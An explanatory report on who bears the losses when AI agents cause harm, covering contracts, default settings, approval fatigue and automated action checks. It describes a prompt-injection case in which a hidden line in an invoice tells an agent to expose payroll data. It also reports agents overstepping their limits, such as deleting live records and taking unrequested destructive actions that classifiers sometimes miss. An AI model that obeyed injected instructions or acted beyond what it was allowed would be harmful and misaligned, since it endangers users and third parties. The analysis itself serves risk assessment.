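# Who bears the remaining risk when an AI agent causes harm: agent developers, tool providers and end users

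## The parties, the chain of actions and the risk that remains

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves the user to act on its answers, an agent opens the file, runs the command or sends the payment itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language, using tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface. When an agent deletes the wrong records or pays the wrong account, somebody loses money, and several companies and at least one user will usually have contributed to the loss. Deciding who should bear it involves contract, tort law (the law of civil wrongs outside contract) and engineering, since the answer depends partly on who could have prevented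 the loss.

The model developer trains the language model. The agent developer builds and ships the product around it. A tool provider supplies a service, connector or add-on through which the agent acts, such as a database host or a payment service. The end user runs the agent for its own purposes and may be a consumer or a business. The law often treats consumers and businesses differently. A third party has no contract with any of these parties but suffers harm from the agent.

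One company can hold two of the roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and also makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude is the model and Claude Code is the "harness", the surrounding program that supplies file access, permission checks and the loop that strings actions together. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many agent developers build on a model that another firm trained. An agent developer also does not have to be a company. OpenClaw, a widely discussed personal assistant, is an open-source project. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, describes a longer chain, in which the organisation that deploys an agent is separate from the people who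 operate it. Here, a firm and its staff count together as the business user.

### A request to tidy the storage

A hypothetical bookkeeping practice of eight people keeps its own records and its clients' records with a cloud storage company. The storage bill keeps growing, so the owner installs an agent and asks it to clear out old duplicates and reduce the cost.

The business user controls that instruction, which leaves most of the decision open. It doesn't define "old", and two files with the same name may be last year's payroll and this year's.

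The agent product then sends the model the request, the agent developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text containing a plan and a first proposed action. Through training, the model developer has shaped how well the model plans and how often it pauses for input. The agent developer wrote the code that turns the model's text into action. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) emphasizes that however bad the model's recommendation, the software around it determines whether anything happens. On that reasoning, an agent developer cannot simply blame the model.

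The agent first asks the storage company for a list of files through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and donated it to an industry foundation about a year later (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Its maintainers put downloads of its main software kits in July at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The storage company runs an MCP server, a program that lets the agent list, read, copy, share and delete files. The tool provider controls which operations are available and what each one does, and the model chooses among them.

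An agent that reads files can be attacked through them. An invoice from a stranger might contain a line in white type instructing any AI system to make the payroll folder public. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads to turn it against its user. It can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Agent developers can defend against it to some extent (Claude Code, for instance, scans tool results for suspicious content), and so can tool providers, by cleaning what their servers return. The attacker is most to blame but may never be found, in which case someone in the chain bears the loss.

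To delete anything, the agent must present a credential, a digital key that the business user gave it at set-up. If the key carries the user's full rights, the agent can delete whatever the user can. The business user chose that key, but the tool provider decided which keys exist. If a service offers only full access or none, even a careful user cannot give the agent partial access. IMDA recommends keys that open only what the task needs and that expire. It also acknowledges that current permission systems usually use predefined scopes and assume a single human behind each login, which suits agents poorly.

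At this point the agent may pause and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one proposed action. The agent developer controls which actions trigger a prompt, what the prompt displays and how the product behaves by default. The owner controls the answer, and can often reduce the number of prompts or switch them off. IMDA advises organisations to require human approval before irreversible steps such as permanent deletion or payment. The draft Model Context Protocol specification for tools recommends ("should") that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that agent products ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, but it requires ("must") servers to check their inputs and enforce access controls.

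The owner may see no prompt at all. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor in auto mode, where a separate model, called an automated action check, reviews most actions in the user's place. A tool provider can also ask the user its own questions, and the July release of MCP made this easier for servers that keep no running connection. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database host Supabase, said in the release post that the change would let Supabase's tools ask the user to confirm before running a query that would delete data.

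In the bookkeeper's case a prompt does appear, with a list of 6,000 file names, and the owner clicks "allow". The storage company deletes the duplicates, along with the live ledgers of several clients. The damage now depends on how long the storage company keeps deleted files and whether the firm has a backup elsewhere. The agent developer can do little by this stage. Claude Code, for example, can restore files that its own editing tools changed, but usually not those changed by a command it ran.

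Nobody chose to delete the ledgers. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that this is why tort law struggles with agents, since the user may not have fully chosen the harmful path and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. Burgess assigns responsibility more readily. In this account, each party answers for what it accepts from the party before it. The agent's owner must protect the end user from harm and resolve any problems involving outsiders, while the end user has the final responsibility for using the chain at all. Terms and conditions make the end user responsible for safe usage and the provider responsible for serious bugs. This is one author's theory of causation and has no legal force. It also works best when the accepting party can tell what it is accepting, which an owner looking at 6,000 file names can hardly do.

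### What precautions leave behind

Security specialists call the risk that remains after all protective measures residual risk. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives three versions of this definition that differ only in wording. IMDA adds that some risk always remains, and that the organisation deploying the agent has to judge whether it is acceptable.

To divide losses, it helps to measure the remaining risk as an expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The calculation should include only the precautions that the parties actually take. An instruction in a manual to use a restricted key does not reduce the risk if the owner uses the master key.

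Suppose that without precautions the agent has a 4 per cent chance each year of deleting live records, which would cause $100,000 in damage. The expected loss is 0.04 × $100,000, or $4,000 a year. The owner switches to a restricted key, and the chance falls to 1 per cent. The storage company starts keeping deleted files for 30 days, and the damage falls to $20,000, because the firm can recover any file it notices is missing within that time. The expected loss is now 0.01 × $20,000, or $200 a year, which is the residual risk. Further precautions could reduce it, but eventually the next one would cost more than it saves.

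The calculation so far has not included liability, which determines who pays the $20,000 in the unlucky year. The table compares three possible liability rules and, for simplicity, leaves out the storage company.

| Rule | Firm pays | Agent developer pays | Expected loss per year, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss stays with the firm | $20,000 | $0 | $200 |
| Even split | $10,000 | $10,000 | $200 |
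| Developer liable, but only up to $1,200 | $18,800 | $1,200 | $200 |

The last column stays the same as long as the rule doesn't change how anyone behaves, but it may well do so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the standard argument from Steven Shavell's economic analysis of accident law that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm most cheaply. Where several parties can each reduce it, a party that the rule spares entirely has an incentive to spend too little on prevention. Under the $1,200 limit, the developer's expected bill for a customer like this one is $12 a year. Under the even split it is $100, which would justify more engineering to prevent harm.

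### Who suffers the loss

The bookkeeping firm is the first victim, since its own records are gone. Contracts it accepted at sign-up govern its dealings with the agent developer and the storage company, and any claim it makes starts from those terms.

One of the bookkeeper's clients, a restaurant, misses a tax deadline because its ledger has vanished. The restaurant has a contract with the bookkeeper but none with the agent developer, and may not have known that an agent was involved. Its natural claim is against the bookkeeper, who then has to try to recover the money from the vendors under the vendors' terms.

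Now suppose that the line of white type also worked and the payroll folder became public. A waiter at the restaurant finds their bank details online. The waiter has no contract with the bookkeeper, the storage company, the agent developer or the model developer, so the waiter is a third party. The terms the bookkeeper clicked through do not bind the waiter, whose claim must rest on tort law or a statute such as a data-protection act. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies this as a gap in present arrangements, because contracts divide a loss between the deploying company and its provider but do nothing for the injured person.

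### The legal vocabulary

Negligence means harming someone by failing to take the reasonable care owed to them. The waiter might argue that the bookkeeper was careless to give an agent a master key, but would have to prove that this was careless and that it caused the leak. Strict liability, best known for its use with defective products, requires no proof of carelessness. Legal scholars have suggested that agent developers could face claims for defective design, but according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), no established doctrine yet covers the failures of autonomous agents.

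Comparative fault divides a loss by share of blame. If a court puts 40 per cent of the blame on the agent developer and 60 per cent on the firm, the firm recovers $8,000 of its $20,000 loss. In many US states, however, a claimant who carries more than half the blame recovers nothing, so the weight a court gives to one click on "allow" could determine whether the firm recovers anything.

When more than one party is liable to the same victim, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the full sum from any one of them. That party must then pursue the others for their shares. The rule protects victims when a defendant has no money, which is a real possibility if the agent developer is a volunteer project or the user is a firm of eight people. The cost falls on whichever solvent company the victim can sue, even if that company was only slightly to blame.

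The last two terms are contract terms. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. For example, a business user might promise to reimburse the agent developer if an outsider sues over how the user ran the agent. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, often to the past year's fees. The $1,200 in the table is a cap of this kind. A cap binds only those who agreed to it, so the waiter could in principle recover more from the developer than the developer's own customer can.

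### Two jobs for the user

Agent vendors commonly leave two tasks to the end user. The first is host security, which means protecting the computer, account or network environment where the agent runs. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw illustrates the work involved. IMDA describes the default settings as permissive and tells organisations to tighten them, then test the restrictions by trying forbidden actions. It also tells them to give the agent its own identity and credentials, keep it off work or personal devices that hold sensitive data, and log everything it does.

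The second is approval diligence, the care vendors expect users to take when reading and judging approval prompts. For the bookkeeper, it would have meant going through the 6,000 names, spotting the live ledgers among them and refusing approval. When an automated action check answers the prompts instead, the user only has to choose that setting or leave the default in place.

It makes sense to give users some of this work, because only the owner knows which ledgers are live, and no vendor can lock the owner's laptop. But IMDA warns that continuous human oversight of agents becomes impractical at scale, and that people who approve many requests tire of them and come to trust the system too much. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the person who approves the last step is also legally exposed, while the designer of the component that caused the error may not be.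 When a vendor has told a user to prevent a loss that the user could not realistically have prevented, deciding whether the user should also pay for it requires distinguishing between who was told to prevent the loss, who could have prevented it, and who ends up paying.

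## How documents, defaults and contracts place the risk on users

Agent developers leave users responsible for securing the host machine and for checking the agent's actions before approving them. They do this through security documentation, which describes what a careful user would do; default settings, which determine what happens if the user does nothing; and contract terms, which govern what the customer can recover from the developer afterwards. A developer can change one of these without changing the others, so its software may take over a task while the customer stays liable for the result.

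### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* limits support to one "trust boundary" per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. The gateway is the control program that passes messages to the agent and applies the agent's permissions. Everyone who can message the agent shares its authority to use tools, so people who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or user accounts.

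If the bookkeeping practice's eight staff share a gateway, the newest employee can direct the agent to any file the agent's credentials open. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox (a walled-off environment that limits what a program can reach) can also read the transcripts of every other user's conversations on that gateway. OpenClaw documents this behaviour and does not count it as a vulnerability.

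OpenClaw's default set-up for a single trusted operator also lets the agent run commands on the host without an approval prompt. OpenClaw calls this "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself". Users can turn prompts on, but OpenClaw describes them as guardrails for the operator's intent. It recommends sandboxing and host isolation for strong boundaries, because the approval check cannot account for every way a command might load other code.

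The OpenClaw project also lists the kinds of bug report it closes without action, including reports of attacks that rely on prompt injection alone and don't bypass a policy, a login or a sandbox. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent is OpenClaw on these default settings. It reads the invoice with the hidden line in white type, obeys the line, and runs a command that makes the payroll folder public. The project would probably close a report of this incident, because the attacker stole no password and escaped no sandbox, and the default settings allow the command. The same leak could qualify as a vulnerability if the owner had turned on approval prompts and the attack had got around them, so fewer failures count as faults in the software when a user sets fewer restrictions.

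This policy makes engineering sense because no developer has a complete defence against prompt injection, so a project that accepted every successful injection as a bug could never fix them all. OpenClaw tells users to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the resulting damage. But the default does little to limit the damage from commands, so the user has to do it.

A longer guide from May 2026 calls OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment" and warns that no set-up is perfectly secure. It advises users to start with the smallest access that still works and widen it later. Its "hardened baseline" is a block of settings that refuses host commands, confines file access to the agent's workspace and accepts connections only from the same machine. An audit command flags risky settings and can repair some of them. The repairs listed in the guide include tightening file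 permissions and group-chat rules, but not turning on approval prompts. A user who follows the guide gets a far more restricted agent than a user who accepts the default.

### Claude Code's changing default

Anthropic has revised its security page for Claude Code as the product has changed. By October 2025, *How we approach security* had a short passage headed "User responsibility", in which Anthropic told users that Claude Code had only the permissions they granted and that they were responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands before approving them. The product still matched that description in June 2026, when Anthropic described "strict read-only permissions by default" and said the agent needed approval before running shell commands.

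By August, Anthropic had added auto mode to the page. It explained that an automated check, which it calls a classifier, reviews actions "instead of you". At that point, the starting mode depended on the user's plan and settings and on how they opened the program. In the version last modified on 30 October, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for the terminal and VS Code.

Anthropic has only partly relieved users of the reviewing job, though the new opening might suggest it has done so entirely. It removed the sentence about granted permissions but kept the other one: "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval."

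That sentence now covers fewer actions. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file or runs most commands, so the user can review those actions first. In auto mode, the automated action check decides most cases, and the user sees only those that the product still raises or that the user's own rules reserve. If the check wrongly allows a deletion, the user never had the chance to approve or refuse it, and responsibility for it depends on the contract.

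Anthropic divides responsibility for securing the host according to whose machine runs the agent. In manual mode on a user's own computer, Claude Code asks before its file tools write outside the project folder, but a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. The user has to turn on sandboxing to restrict such commands at the operating-system level. In cloud sessions on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic isolates each session, limits network access by default and keeps the user's GitHub credentials outside the session's virtual machine. If a business routes cloud sessions to its own infrastructure, it becomes responsible for isolation, outgoing network traffic and those credentials.

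Anthropic also leaves users to judge tool providers. It reviews connectors against listing criteria before adding them to its directory but does not audit the security of any MCP server. It encourages users to write their own servers or choose providers they trust.

### Codex and dots

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts with tighter limits. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its network access is off by default. On a user's computer, an operating-system sandbox typically confines Codex to the current workspace, and a separate approval policy controls when it must stop and ask for permission. The cloud version runs in containers that OpenAI manages, away from the user's computer.

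OpenAI sends approval prompts to the user by default, but the user can choose a reviewer agent instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the main agent then keeps the same sandbox and the same file and network limits. If the reviewer makes a bad decision, it can let one action through the sandbox boundary, but the boundary still applies to later actions. The user can also remove the sandbox entirely with the "danger-full-access" setting.

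An owner who keeps the default settings therefore faces a very different risk with each product. After reading the poisoned invoice, Codex would need approval before using the network to send the payroll file anywhere, while OpenClaw would let the command run.

OpenAI also sells consumer agents called dots. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* presented them in September 2026 as always-on agents and covered permissions and the review of actions under the heading "You're always in control". In December the company extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that finds a price cut on a television its user recently bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

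OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which apply to consumers and businesses, make users responsible for the actions that dots take and the content they share. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions. They are also responsible for purchases made on their behalf, and must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September, the day after the launch.

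The oversight clause resembles negligence's standard of reasonable care, because it sets no fixed number of checks. A user may find out how much oversight was "appropriate" only after something has gone wrong. If a user's dot buys the wrong thing, the payment clause directs the user to the bank and offers no refund from OpenAI.

### What the contracts provide

A warranty is a vendor's promise about the quality or performance of its product. A vendor that supplies a product "as is" makes no such promise. The table compares Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which is the consumer agreement for users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The OpenAI column also includes the duties in OpenAI's service terms, which prevail if the two documents conflict.

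| Term | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, business | OpenAI, consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty of performance | None | None | None |
| Cap on the vendor's liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees, with the same cap for the customer | Twelve months' fees for the service concerned or $100, whichever is greater |
| Indemnity from the vendor | None | Intellectual-property claims over paid use | None |
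| Indemnity from the customer | Losses related to any use of the service | Outsiders' claims over the customer's inputs, data or prohibited uses | Outsiders' claims over use, but only if the user is a business or organisation |
| Who answers for the agent's acts | The user, for "all Actions" | The customer, for all activity under its account | The user, for agents' actions and purchases |

OpenAI's business contract is closer to Anthropic's. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* describes two limits on both sides' liability, an exclusion of indirect damages and a cap tied to twelve months. It also quotes exceptions to the cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities. OpenAI indemnifies its API and Enterprise customers against intellectual-property claims over outputs, but the indemnity excludes beta features and lapses if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features.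 It helps a customer accused of copying someone's code, but not one whose agent deleted a ledger.

Other large vendors have similar consumer terms. Loyal Agents, a project that campaigns for agent providers to accept duties of loyalty to users, reviewed the terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. It found that all four shifted risk to the user and that paying for a consumer subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 and twelve months' fees. The project is not neutral, but the Anthropic and OpenAI terms support its finding on risk.

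Loyal Agents also found clauses in OpenAI's and xAI's business contracts denying that the vendor is the customer's agent. Here "agent" has its legal meaning of someone who acts for another person and owes that person duties, including loyalty. A company that sells AI "agents" may therefore want to rule out any suggestion that it is its customers' legal agent.

Suppose the bookkeeping practice pays $100 a month and suffers the $20,000 loss from the earlier example. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability for all damages, including direct ones, as far as the law permits, and would cap any remaining liability at $600. The commercial terms would cap it at $1,200, but they also exclude certain consequential and indirect losses, including lost data and lost profits. The practice would have to argue that the cost of rebuilding its ledgers was a direct loss, and it could easily recover nothing.

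The subscription plan determines which of these documents applies. Anthropic puts Claude Code users on Team, Enterprise and API accounts under its commercial terms, and those on Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans under its consumer terms. A practice whose owner signs up for Max may therefore get the lower cap and the broader indemnity. Mandatory law may limit such terms, particularly for consumers, but an eight-person business may not count as a consumer.

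### Does anyone warrant that the agent works as documented?

Some software vendors promise that their product will perform as its documentation describes. Such a promise could make an agent's vendor responsible if, for example, a sandbox failed to confine the agent as described.

*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an article by Mack for Stanford's CodeX centre, reports that 17 per cent of AI contracts contain this kind of warranty, compared with 42 per cent of contracts for ordinary online software. This widely repeated comparison is based on a sample of AI vendors' contracts and uses data from TermScout, a company that rates the fairness of technology contracts.

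Mack thanks TermScout for access to data from thousands of IT services agreements but does not say how many were AI contracts or how the sample was chosen. The figures cover AI vendors in general, so they may not hold for agents. The article also reports a separate 17 per cent figure, the share of AI contracts that commit the vendor to comply with all applicable laws (36 per cent for ordinary online software). The warranty comparison is reasonable evidence that such warranties were less common in the AI contracts sampled, but it is too limited to show the exact size of the difference.

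Liability caps differ much less. In Mack's data, 88 per cent of AI vendors cap their own liability, against 81 per cent of online software vendors generally. AI vendors have mostly applied an existing practice to products that can do more damage. On warranties, Mack reports the vendors' reply that it is hard to make firm promises about systems that behave probabilistically. That is a fair objection to warranting that the model will always choose well, but a weaker one to warranting a sandbox or a permission rule, which is ordinary software that either blocks a command or doesn't.

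Documentation can nevertheless create obligations for the customer. OpenAI requires API customers to use its interfaces only in accordance with the applicable documentation, and Anthropic's consumer terms require users to follow any guidelines posted on the services. A customer who ignores these instructions can therefore breach the contract. But if the product doesn't match its description, an "as is" clause leaves the customer without a warranty claim.

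### What the instruments can and cannot do

A contract binds whoever accepts it, within the limits of the law, and can also protect companies that never signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both extend their disclaimers and liability caps to their suppliers, so a user who seeks compensation from a supplier instead of the vendor may face the same limits.

The cap does not bind a third party such as the waiter, but an indemnity may require the user to pay for the waiter's claim. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, the user must cover Anthropic's losses related to any use of the service, which could include the waiter's damages and Anthropic's legal fees. The commercial indemnity is narrower, but it covers claims related to data the customer provided, which might include a payroll folder. It does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law or breach of contract.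 Where it does apply, the twelve-month cap does not limit what the customer owes, because the cap excludes indemnities.

So under the commercial terms the practice could recover at most $1,200 for its own loss, but there would be no cap on what it could owe Anthropic for someone else's. But the indemnity is worth only what the practice can pay, so if the waiter won a large judgment and the practice had few assets, the vendor would bear most of it.

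Security documentation has less direct legal force. OpenClaw's list of non-vulnerabilities determines how the project handles bug reports, so a researcher who reports a prompt injection has little ground to complain when the project closes the report. But a court deciding whether the software was defective would apply its own test, and users do not agree to a contract just by reading a security page.

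Either side in a lawsuit can still use documentation as evidence. Suppose the waiter sued both the practice and OpenClaw's developers. The developers could point to the hardened baseline, which the guide's heading says takes 60 seconds, and argue that the practice had neglected an easy precaution. Under comparative fault, that could increase the practice's share of the loss. The practice could reply that the developers had told users to assume the model can be manipulated, and so had foreseen this kind of harm when they chose to let OpenClaw run commands without prompts. A Claude Code user accused of failing to review a command could likewise cite Anthropic's statement that a classifier reviews actions "instead of you".

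### The vendors' case

Vendors have good reasons for leaving some of the risk with users. Users know their files and host better than the vendor does, and they choose the task and the credentials. An agent developer, by contrast, sells the same product to someone sorting holiday photos and to a practice that holds clients' tax records. OpenAI's clause on dots reflects this reasoning and begins with the user's decisions about access, authority and instructions.

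If all subscribers paid the same fee and the vendor covered every loss, the person with the holiday photos would help pay for the practice's risk, and the practice would have less reason to restrict its keys or keep a backup. Anthropic states in its consumer terms that it would not offer the services without the limits on its liability.

These arguments work best for decisions that only the user can make, such as which files matter, and do less to justify a permissive default. OpenAI doesn't know what a Codex user keeps on the laptop either, yet by default it turns the network off and confines the agent to its workspace. A vendor that doesn't know whether a computer holds holiday photos or payroll records has a reason to start with settings that are safe for payroll records. OpenClaw's developers could answer that people install a personal assistant because they want it to act, and that a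 strict default would lead many of them to switch off every restriction. That may be true, but that argument relies on convenience rather than on the user's better knowledge of the host.

Vendors also know more than users about the risks of their products. Anthropic is far better placed than any one customer to measure how often Claude Code's automated action check allows something harmful, and only Anthropic can retrain the check. A bookkeeper can turn auto mode off but has little basis for judging whether that would make their practice safer.

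The user's knowledge of the purpose also matters less as agents choose more of their own tasks. OpenAI advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask", and it enables them by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, so a business that doesn't want them may have to turn them off. The service terms still make the customer responsible for what dots do.

Some customers have begun to resist this arrangement. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) explains that it was reasonable for customers to bear responsibility for using a tool when the AI was passive and a human made every consequential decision. It reports that agents are straining that model, and that sophisticated buyers now push for defined service descriptions, performance warranties and audit rights. An eight-person practice that signs up online will usually have to accept the standard terms.

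## Whether users catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them

Vendors make users responsible for reviewing an agent's actions, but this prevents losses only if users notice the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It explains why the company was replacing most approval prompts with its automated action check. Anthropic was defending its own decision, but it gave enough detail for readers to test its reasoning.

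### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

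Of 1,053 testers asked to approve a command, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

By subtraction, the tester and auto mode both stopped the command 137 times and both missed it 110 times. Auto mode would have stopped most of the commands that testers caught, so adding human review to it would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Testers caught about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, well below their overall rate.

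The share of dangerous commands that testers refused also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of that fall may be because people who click without reading get through more prompts, so they make up more of the testers who reach the fiftieth.

The testers probably caught fewer dangerous commands because the setting was artificial. They had no files of their own to lose, and they were there to finish a task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes the same problem in earlier research on browser security. In a 2007 laboratory study, 53 per cent of participants clicked through a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those using their own login details did. In a later study, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them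 to click through. Still, the gap in Anthropic's results is large. If people on their own machines refused three times as often as the testers did, they would catch about 41 per cent of the dangerous commands, less than half of auto mode's share.

A more important limitation is that every command was clearly dangerous, so a person or a model could recognise the danger from the text. The experiment doesn't show which would do better when the danger depends on a fact that only the user knows, as it did with the bookkeeper's live ledgers. It also didn't measure how many harmless commands people and models would have refused. As the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, auto mode would still have let 11 per cent of the harmful actions through.

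### What users do in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of approval prompts. Even careful users could have a high approval rate, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. The rate is worrying mainly because tests showed that people also approve commands they should refuse.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files and counted user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information the user needed to judge the action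 (some reports involved both).

Professional developers describe similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the share was still 61 per cent. These developers were much more careful about the code they would have to maintain than about the commands the agent ran while writing it. The answers are self-reported, and people are more likely to understate this kind of lapse than exaggerate it.

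Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Production-level harm, such as deleting rows from the database of a live system that a business depends on, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

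This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those working on the most sensitive systems may have kept manual approval for that reason. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often each mode produces a flagged session. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate instead of the lower one. The manual figure still confirms that serious damage happens in real work while a person is approving the actions.

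Developers nevertheless correct their agents often. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. They interrupted it mid-task in only 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns.

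So these users did pay attention, but mostly to results after the agent had finished. Checking afterwards works for a badly written function, which the agent can rewrite, but does little about a sent payment or a deleted backup. In Wu and colleagues' survey, too, 65 per cent of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, compared with 34 per cent who did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The SWE-chat developers are early adopters who volunteered their logs, and may watch their agents more closely than most people do.

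### Why attention fades

Habituation means that people respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence. Each harmless prompt gives users more reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and reading every prompt carefully takes time and usually gains them nothing. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that careful approval defeats the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey that followed the interviews, 47.7 per cent of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

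The largest early body of evidence comes from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt used data collected by Chrome and Firefox to study more than 25 million security warnings shown during everyday browsing in May and June 2013. Users heeded most warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), clicking through only 9 to 23 per cent of them, depending on the browser. Those warnings were almost always correct. Users clicked through SSL warnings far more often. These warnings appear when the browser cannot verify a secure connection, often only because a website is badly configured.

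Akhawe and Felt also found that users paid less attention when warnings came more often, and that technically skilled users seemed to ignore them more. They used a preference for pre-release versions of the browser as a proxy for skill. The results suggest that people heed warnings that are rare and usually right. Approval prompts from agents, however, are frequent and usually concern harmless actions.

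Repetition can't be the whole explanation. A 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and others examined the permission screen that Android phones showed when a user installed an app, which happens much less often than an agent asks for approval. Few users paid attention to those screens or understood them, according to the summary in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). Poor understanding may be another cause, since users who don't understand one request have little reason to read the next.

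People who review agents' work also show signs of habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers of code changes that agents submit to open-source projects. They compared each reviewer's early and late reviews and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Improvement in the agents over time does not seem to explain the rise, which remained after they controlled for calendar time. The changes did not get smaller either, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. Reviewers also put less effort into comments, and changes waited longer in the queue. Yu and colleagues therefore attribute the rise more to habituation under a growing workload than to well-founded trust.

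Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70 per cent of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference persisted after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and click through more prompts. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Sterner warnings in a vendor's documentation are therefore unlikely to do much about approval fatigue.

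A more favourable reading is that experienced users move from approving each step to supervising the agent's work as a whole. Anthropic's usage research from February, as described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users automatically approved everything in about 20 per cent of sessions and that the share grew with experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Supervising this way may be sensible when mistakes are reversible, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already done the damage.

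### How well the automated check performs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing the user's approval click with a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The model does not see the agent's explanations or the material that tools return, so the agent's arguments and instructions hidden in, for example, an invoice can't influence it directly. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass rechecks them. In the design described there, actions that only read data and edits to files inside the project folder skip the check.

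The check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 9 (17 per cent) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, though with so small a sample, a standard confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning to tidy a code submission, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

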